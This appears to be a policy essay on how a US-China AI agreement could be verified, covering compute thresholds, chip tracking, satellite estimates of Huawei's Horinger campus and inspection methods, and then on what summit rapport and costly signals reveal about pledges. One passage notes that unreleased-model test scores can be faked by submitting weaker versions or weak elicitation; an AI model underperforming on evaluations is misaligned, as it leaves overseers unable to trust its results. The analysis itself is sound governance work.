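No US-China pledge found so far limits how anyone trains or releases an AI model. The AI Dialogue covers testing and incident warnings "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to the ChinaTechNews article *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Researchers have nevertheless worked out in some detail how governments could check such a limit if they agreed on one. Most of their proposals start from computing power, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling.

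### How a training run looks from outside

Take a run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. An Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers use as a standard unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that a developer gets 40% of that. With 30,000 chips:

- 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second
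- 10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) = about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the run would draw about 30 MW continuously for three months, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes use. The electricity company would certainly notice, and anyone with good satellite images could probably identify the building by its cooling equipment, but neither the power draw nor the images would show that the chips were training a model.

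A developer willing to wait longer can use fewer chips, and a smaller training run also needs fewer. The times below use the same assumptions, and the building descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers | 96 days | 10 days |
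| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same equipment, on a surprisingly small building | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 8 years |

Satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw about 10 MW or more. A limit of 10^26 operations per training run would therefore be fairly easy to verify, since a data center below that size would need most of a year to reach it. A limit of 10^25 would be harder to verify, because 3,000 chips drawing 3 MW could reach it in 96 days in a building that looks like many others.

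### Finding the chips

An agreement would normally begin with an inventory, in which each government declares its AI chips and their locations, then reports new ones as they leave the factory. Inspectors compare serial numbers in the racks with the list. This detects missing chips, but it requires access to factories, sales records and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. Only three produce the fast memory, for example. This is less helpful with China, which has its own chip industry. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by March 2026, and only Beijing could make it disclose its records.

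Chips already in circulation are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 clusters of the size in the example. Smuggling adds to the problem. EconoTimes relayed a report in November that a single network had supplied Chinese companies with at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts these at about a million H100s in 2026.

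A government can use satellites to look for data centres in another country without that country's permission. In one trial that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software spotted every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A government that wanted to hide a larger one could disguise the cooling or put the chips inside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal.

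Electricity records could also help inspectors identify data centres, whose load hardly changes at night, when offices use much less power. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have flat loads too. Inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, which in China means the state's, and a site with its own gas turbines might never appear in the records.

### What the roofs of Horinger reveal

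Outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity without access to the site. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on each roof and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which gave a capacity of 286 MW for four buildings. They excluded some nearly identical buildings to the north because these had far too few cooling towers for AI chips.

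The researchers then looked for signs that the site was operating. One image showed vapour over a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in a public directory, also mentions parked cars. Three buildings were running by August. To estimate the site's computing capacity, the researchers assumed that about 76% of the rack space was in use, the reported rate for the area, and used Huawei's sales figures to guess which chips filled it. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

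The satellite estimate for Horinger is more useful than the published totals for China's data centres, which differ by a factor of 15 according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). But its 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so if Beijing declared 40,000 or 140,000 there under some future agreement, the estimate couldn't show that either figure was wrong. Those two figures differ by more than three times the size of the cluster in the worked example.

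The images show even less about how the campus is used, because a cooling tower gives off the same vapour whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. If the whole campus worked on one model at the 40% rate, it could complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days, or from 21 to 80 days across the interval. The images don't show whether it does this ten times a year or never. Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's documents that much of the campus is for training and running large models, and they expect it to have many customers.

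Size alone is also a poor guide, because the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

### Checking what the chips are doing

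Inspectors have to enter a data centre to learn how its chips are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, would station inspectors in data centres and have any chips switched off if their activity could not be verified. Cameras, heat sensors and meters on the power and network cables would monitor the remaining chips. The draft would also allow inspectors to slow the connections between chips. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers does, so slower connections would obstruct training but still let the chips answer customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites, though uranium is easier to recognise than a prohibited computation.

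Inspecting declared sites won't reveal training on chips kept elsewhere. Inspectors could also miss training at a declared site, because it no longer looks so different from ordinary use of a model. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at problems and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating those attempts looks much like running the model for customers.

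Records of computation can settle some of these doubts. In outline, the method works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model every hour, along with the data it used, and lodges a cryptographic hash of each copy with the inspectors.
2. After the run, the inspectors pick some of those hours at random.
3. They take the saved copy from the start of each chosen hour and repeat the hour's training on chips they trust.
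4. If the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences, the record of that hour is almost certainly honest.

A 96-day run has about 2,300 hours. If the developer had falsified one in twenty, inspectors who repeated 60 hours chosen at random would have only about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of missing every false one, while redoing less than 3% of the computation. This check works only if the developer has declared the run.

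Inspectors would need to see saved copies of the model, and anyone who took one would have the product of the whole training run. The two sides could repeat the work in a sealed room, but they would first have to agree on which chips to use, and neither is likely to trust the other's, whether Huawei's or Nvidia's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, across the field, the methods best suited to treaties still need research, while those ready today suit treaties poorly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often replace the missing technology. That is technically plausible but politically difficult, because Beijing would have to let foreigners into the data centers at Horinger and Washington would have to let Chinese officials into Colossus 2.

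Only people can reveal some things, such as a second set of records or an order to keep a project out of the official ones. Interviews and whistleblowing require little equipment, but staff must be able to speak privately without losing their jobs or their freedom. Both countries treat passing trade secrets to a foreign government as a serious crime, so an agreement would have to exempt conversations with inspectors. There may also be few potential informants, because an employer can limit how many people know a project's purpose and a small site employs few people. A dishonest informant could also invent a violation. Even so, a tip that gives an address is valuable because inspectors can visit the site.

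### The trouble with a limit on computation

Monitoring AI development through computing power assumes that dangerous models need a lot of it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason to doubt this. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training and called it very bad news for agreements based on computing power. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

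A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore have missed several of the year's most capable models. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that include an outright ban above some number of operations, and two of them set it at 10^27. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports cofounder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic has recommended a lower regulatory threshold, 10^25, since June. That threshold suits a regulator who can demand a company's records better than a rival government relying on satellites, because a run of 10^25 operations fits in a building that satellites can't pick out. Outsiders could police a higher limit, but it would miss too many models.

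Computing power still matters. McCandlish calls it an important foundation of AI research, and a developer must run many experiments to learn how to train a good model cheaply. Counting a company's total chips may therefore remain more useful than limiting the computing power used in any single training run. But once the method is public or stolen, another developer can skip most of the experiments. Governments could try to restrict the research itself, the subject of *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), but new ideas, unlike data centers, have no visible infrastructure to monitor.

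OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan likes the measure as a research tool but objects that it ignores what reinforcement learning adds. Any limit on computation also needs a rule for which computation counts. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) notes that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but favors a narrower one that leaves companies free to spend on safety. However, a developer could use any exemption to hide a training run.

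### What a checkable exchange on testing would need

If computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, the alternative is to test the model. The most relevant item on the Dialogue's agenda is therefore the exchange of pre-release testing practices, which Bessent listed in November. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The testers measure how much more often the group with the model's help succeeds.

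Outsiders could check the exchange only if each government named the developers and models it covers and the office that does the testing, and published the date of each test and the version of the procedure used. The two sides could also share more than this, though each further disclosure would be harder to make.

| What each side shares | What the other side learns | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
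| Its written procedure | Which dangers it looks for | Little in most fields; in biology, which steps of an attack are hardest |
| Its scores on a model that anyone can download | Whether its testers get the same answer | Almost nothing, since the model is already public |
| Its scores on its own companies' unreleased models | What is coming, and how dangerous it might be | Where its companies are ahead or behind |
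| Supervised access to those models | Whether the scores are true | Weak points in the safeguards, and answers that could help train a copy |

The best place to start would be comparing test scores on a public model. Testers in both countries could download the same Chinese open model, run the same test and publish their results on the same day. If one team found that the model could break into a practice network and the other found that it couldn't, they would have a specific disagreement to discuss. Neither country would need to expose a company secret, but they would have to write a new test because the American hacking benchmark is classified. EconoTimes reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, so testers might need a licence to share tools covered by the controls. The ministries say they want to allow normal exchanges.

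Each side would learn much more from scores on unreleased models, but these are easy to fake. A developer could submit a weaker version, or testers could make little effort to draw out what the model can do. The usual remedy is to use outside evaluators. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company would be unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access, and a Chinese laboratory would be just as reluctant to admit Americans. Both sides might accept evaluators from a third country if they reported only whether a model had passed.

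The tests will also need frequent replacement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the American evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that what models can do is becoming harder to measure. If the two governments spent a year negotiating a test, it could be too easy for the models by the time the agreement was signed.

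A pledge to test models "before release" would also fail to cover models that a developer uses only internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the charts Kaplan published include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released. The November model scored well above the company's best public model. A developer can use such a model for its own research for months before deciding to release it, and the pledge would not apply until then. Requiring tests "before first use inside the company" would close this gap, but each government would then have to tell the other that the model existed.

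## What leaders' rapport and summit statements are worth as evidence

The US and China would need years to negotiate inspections of data centres or comparisons of AI model tests. In November 2026 the public could instead see the two leaders being friendly on camera, which is a more traditional kind of evidence.

### The displays in Shenzhen

When Trump landed on Wednesday 18 November, Xi was waiting on the tarmac, and the two men hugged briefly. A girl gave Trump a bouquet, a military band played both national anthems and fighter jets flew overhead, according to Xinhua's *Xi welcomes Trump at Shenzhen airport* (2026). Ng reported that Xi had not greeted any other foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012. According to The Hitavada's *Xi welcomes Trump in China with a rare hug* (2026), the last Chinese leader to do so before Xi was Mao Zedong, who welcomed the Soviet leader Nikita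 Khrushchev nearly seventy years ago.

Chinese officials choose carefully who meets a visitor, so the welcome is some evidence of Beijing's priorities. The Korea Times' *Xi's airport greeting for Trump breaks decades-long precedent* (2026) reported that Vice President Han Zheng had met Trump in Beijing in May. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who is on bad terms with Beijing, got military guards and a protocol official. Beijing evidently put relations with Trump first that week, but the welcome is not evidence about cooperation on AI.

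Xi was also returning a favour when he met Trump at the airport. Trump and his wife had done the same for him eight weeks earlier, in September, and Xi told Trump that China values "reciprocating goodwill". The AI pledges contain no exchange as clear as this.

The next day Trump held out a hand to Xi on an escalator, and Xi took him lightly by the wrist and stepped up beside him. Before their talks, Trump called Xi "my friend" and spoke of their "very special relationship". He said they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

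The talks lasted an hour. China's readouts and Ng's report mention at least ten subjects, from Taiwan to the Strait of Hormuz. If each subject had received equal time, AI would have had at most six minutes, or three if interpreters repeated everything.

Xinhua reported that the two sides agreed to draft an action plan for "strategic stability", but gave no date and did not say who would draft it. Bessent described the understanding on military AI the following day. Neither government announced who would run the AI Dialogue, when it would next meet or when the incident channel would open. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called the trade discussion "robust" but highlighted no specific points.

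Analysts were cautious about what all three of the year's summits achieved. In May, Combs wrote in DigiChina's forum that the Beijing meeting was "stronger on vibes than solutions". In September, CNA's *Warm words, limited deals* (2026) reported that analysts thought rapport had set a warm tone in Washington but that lasting stability would depend on managing unresolved differences. After Shenzhen, Trump hailed the fanfare as a victory, but analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought he had gained little from the three meetings.

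### Costly signals

A leader can hug his counterpart whether or not he means to keep a promise. A statement or gesture is informative when an insincere leader would have much to lose by making it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of such signals. Leaders can tie their hands by committing themselves so publicly that people at home will punish them if they back down, or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops.

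To illustrate tying hands with invented numbers, suppose any government gains 10 points of good publicity by announcing an incident channel. A vague announcement has no downside, so sincere and insincere governments both make one. Announcing the opening date and the responsible official takes 1 point of effort, which leaves a sincere government 9 points ahead. An insincere government also loses 15 points in embarrassment when the date passes and no channel opens, so it ends up 6 points behind. It would do better to stay vague, which makes a published date evidence of sincerity.

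In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do and called this a puzzle. He was writing about conflicts, in which a state wants to look tougher than it is. The same test applies to pledges, where a government is tempted to look more cooperative than it is.

There is some evidence that politicians read signals this way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament. Both kinds of costly signal affected how determined the members judged a leader to be. But the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what a leader said earlier. If so, a public promise constrains a leader only weakly.

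AI pledges bind leaders even less. American farmers notice when China's soybean orders don't arrive, but no comparable group loses money when officials fail to meet about AI. Nobody seems to have complained publicly when November ended without any report of the promised exchange.

### The words and acts of 2026, by cost

| Word or act | What it cost or risked | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
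| Xi's airport welcome | About 20 minutes of his time and a break with custom | Beijing wants calm relations |
| "Very special relationship" | Nothing | Very little |
| Bessent's account of the military understanding | Little, since there is no agreed text to hold anyone to | The leaders probably discussed the subject |
| Matching AI clauses in the September lists | Some embarrassment if nothing follows, though the channel has no deadline | Both governments made the pledge |
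| A November date for the next exchange | Embarrassment if missed, apparently slight | Some intention to meet |
| The US chip rule of 16 November | A spoiled summit or Chinese retaliation | Washington puts its lead in AI above goodwill |
| China's few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip | Computing power that Chinese companies want | Beijing puts self-reliance above buying American chips |

The two most expensive acts in the table are both unfriendly. In DigiChina after the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute proposed using H200 shipments as a test. Washington had approved sales of the chip, so deliveries would show whether China's "security hawks" or "development boosters" were gaining ground. Six months and two summits later, Bessent described "a paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported.

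This shows how little the leaders' friendship affected decisions that mattered to both sides. It does not show that either government is insincere about AI safety, because a country can refuse to depend on its rival's chips and still want a phone call when the rival's AI agent gets into its hospitals.

Staffing an incident channel would be a sunk cost that gives some evidence a government intends to answer. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about five people on 40-hour weeks, allowing for leave. A technical officer and an interpreter on every shift would take ten. Either government could easily afford them, but it would have to find ten qualified people and take them off other work, and a government with no intention of answering could avoid that trouble.

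### What leaders learn from meeting

Some scholars think the costly-signals view misses much of what happens when leaders meet. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that people read each other's intentions from cues such as expression and tone in conversation. He bases this on research into mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when they watch someone else do the same thing. He concludes that leaders can learn more from a meeting than economic models of bargaining predict, even when each has good reason to distrust the other. One of his cases is German reunification, when Western leaders had to persuade Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that a united Germany would not threaten his country.

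Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012), in *The Personal Touch*, make the more limited claim that leaders treat their personal impressions as evidence of sincerity. They examine how Ronald Reagan judged Soviet intentions in the late 1980s and how the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain judged Germany's in the late 1930s. They also discuss the 1961 Vienna summit between John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev, which left a bad impression. Yarhi-Milo said in a Princeton Alumni Weekly interview, *Q&A*, that leaders meeting across a table think of themselves as intelligence analysts, and that their impressions sometimes have more effect than intelligence reports.

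Hall and Yarhi-Milo show that leaders rely on their personal impressions of each other, while Holmes argues that those impressions are often worth relying on. Chamberlain's case supports the first argument but is a problem for the second. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, he told his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Six months later German troops occupied Prague. Many historians also think Khrushchev left Vienna believing that Kennedy was weak, and the next year he put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

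Laboratory experiments also suggest that people are poor at detecting lies. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the subjects were watching strangers with little at stake, so leaders who meet repeatedly may do better, but their counterparts may also be better liars. Engelsberg Ideas' *The political power of knowing your enemy* recounts that Winston Churchill later suggested Hitler was so charming that it was better not to have met him. But Churchill did fly to Moscow in 1942 to meet Stalin.

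Reagan's judgement of Gorbachev turned out much better, but he didn't rely on it alone. Under the intermediate-range missile treaty they signed in 1987, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

Even if Holmes is right, only the people in the room benefit. Trump may have learned something from Xi's manner during their hour together, but outsiders saw only opening remarks and short clips, in which both men knew they were on camera. Outsiders can learn what Trump concluded only from what he chooses to tell them. Xinhua quoted him at the airport as saying that every meeting with Xi had been very pleasant, which doesn't help outsiders tell which meetings went well. In 2018 Trump told a rally that he and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, "fell in love". The two met three times, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

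### What rapport can do, and how long it lasts

Rapport is poor evidence that officials are carrying out a pledge, but it can help them do so. Chinese officials tend to wait for the leadership before dealing with Americans, and they take a public embrace as a sign that contact is safe. In Xinhua's Chinese text on the Shenzhen meeting, Xi says that communication between the two sides' teams must keep up with the leaders, which a ministry could take as an instruction. In Washington, disagreements within the administration were reportedly delaying the military memorandum on crisis communication, and a president who wanted it signed could settle them quickly.

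Leaders can also settle disputes that their officials can't. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement, and ZTE soon stopped its main operations. Trump announced in May that he and Xi were working to get it back into business, and the ban ended in July after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. But settling disputes this way makes rules harder to enforce, because the other side learns that its leader can appeal to the president.

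The third possible benefit of rapport is keeping a channel open when relations worsen. On 17 November China threatened countermeasures over the American chip rule, and the next day Xi was on the tarmac. Friendship may have helped, but Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Korea Times, has a simpler explanation. He says Beijing's overriding aim is to prolong the "fragile calm" for as long as possible, so Xi will look for chances to show Trump courtesy. Rapport may offer little protection, since China refused to talk after the balloon incident, less than three months after Biden and Xi agreed at a three-hour meeting in Bali to keep communication open.

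Trump's phrase "as long as you and I are in charge" also sets a time limit. His term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva channel on AI did not continue after Biden left office. William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy*, an article about Holmes's later book, summarises the sceptics' case that governments change, leaders lie and countries acquire new priorities. Even Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev did not pass automatically to his vice president, George H. W. Bush, who paused for months to review policy towards the Soviet Union after becoming president in 1989. The missile inspections continued through the review and until 2001, almost a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

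The goodwill could weaken well before 2029. CNA reported analysts' concern that shifting politics in Washington would test it, and Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. Members of Congress who want tighter chip controls have no personal relationship with Xi that might restrain them. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in DigiChina after the May summit that the new boards on trade and investment may not increase trust, but could stop either side from arbitrarily wrecking the truce.

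### How far evidence should move an estimate

A warm summit should barely change anyone's mind about whether a pledge is being implemented, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose governments are implementing 300 of 1,000 pledges, so an observer who knows nothing else gives any one of them a 30% chance. To revise that estimate, the observer needs to know how often each kind of evidence appears when a pledge is being implemented and how often it appears when it isn't.

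| Evidence | Seen if implementing | Seen if not | Pledges where it is seen | New chance of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth between the leaders | 90% | 80% | 270 of the 300 and 560 of the 700 | 270 ÷ 830 = 33% |
| Matching named contact points | 60% | 10% | 180 of the 300 and 70 of the 700 | 180 ÷ 250 = 72% |
| Public silence | 40% | 95% | 120 of the 300 and 665 of the 700 | 120 ÷ 785 = 15% |

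Leaders are often warm toward each other whether or not their governments are following through, because they have other reasons to be friendly, such as the one Hass gives. Published contact points are stronger evidence because governments that are doing nothing rarely publish them. This holds even if some governments that are doing the work don't publish them either.

On these figures, it would take about 15 warm summits to persuade an observer as much as one matching pair of contact points. That treats each summit as independent evidence, which overstates their combined weight. If the same wish for calm produced the warmth at every summit, later summits add less evidence than the first.

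If warmth at the summit and silence afterwards are independent pieces of evidence, an observer who saw both would put the probability at about 17%, barely higher than if they had seen only the silence.

How much silence should lower the estimate depends heavily on how secretive governments are about pledges they are implementing. If they kept quiet about 80% of those pledges instead of 40%, silence would lower the chance only from 30% to about 27%. For a promise about software inside weapons, silence may be equally likely whether or not the promise is being kept, in which case the estimate should stay at 30%. An observer who gives silence about a missile system the same weight as silence about a hotline will be too pessimistic about the missile system.

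### Biases in summit evidence

Most of what leaders say to each other is private, and each government chooses what to release. Ng reported that Trump talked about Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, in front of reporters. China left both topics out of its readout, which says only that the leaders exchanged views on international and regional issues. Because China omitted remarks Trump had made in front of reporters, the absence of a private remark on AI from its readout is weak evidence that he didn't make one.

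Governments also select what makes them look good. In its airport story, Xinhua reported that Trump called Xi a great leader. Trump's officials said before the trip that it would bring no Board of Trade agreements, AsiaOne reported, so when none came, the result looked planned rather than like a failure. Leaks are selective too, and the people behind them are less accountable. An official who tells a newspaper that colleagues are blocking an agreement may be describing the dispute accurately while trying to win it, and readers usually can't tell which officials stayed silent.

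Readers can also miss relevant statements because of translation. Xinhua's English readout omits Xi's remark about the teams, the sentence most relevant to follow-through. The Chinese text translates Trump's preferred term literally as 超级智能 (super intelligence), so a search of Chinese statements for the usual 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) would miss his offer to cooperate.

Quick news reports introduce factual errors. *Xi makes unprecedented gesture as Trump arrives in China for summit* (Cole, 2026) calls Cai Qi the vice president, an office held by Han Zheng. The Korea Times' story places Xi's September visit to the United States in May. These errors hardly matter to most readers, but they could mislead anyone trying to rank China's relationships by which officials greet visiting leaders at the airport, or to work out which meeting produced which promise.

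Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to correct for, because it hides success as well as failure. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, pretended to be ill in Pakistan and flew to Beijing for two days of talks that led to President Richard Nixon's visit the next year. An observer that week would have found no photographs, readout or named officials and concluded that the two governments were not talking.
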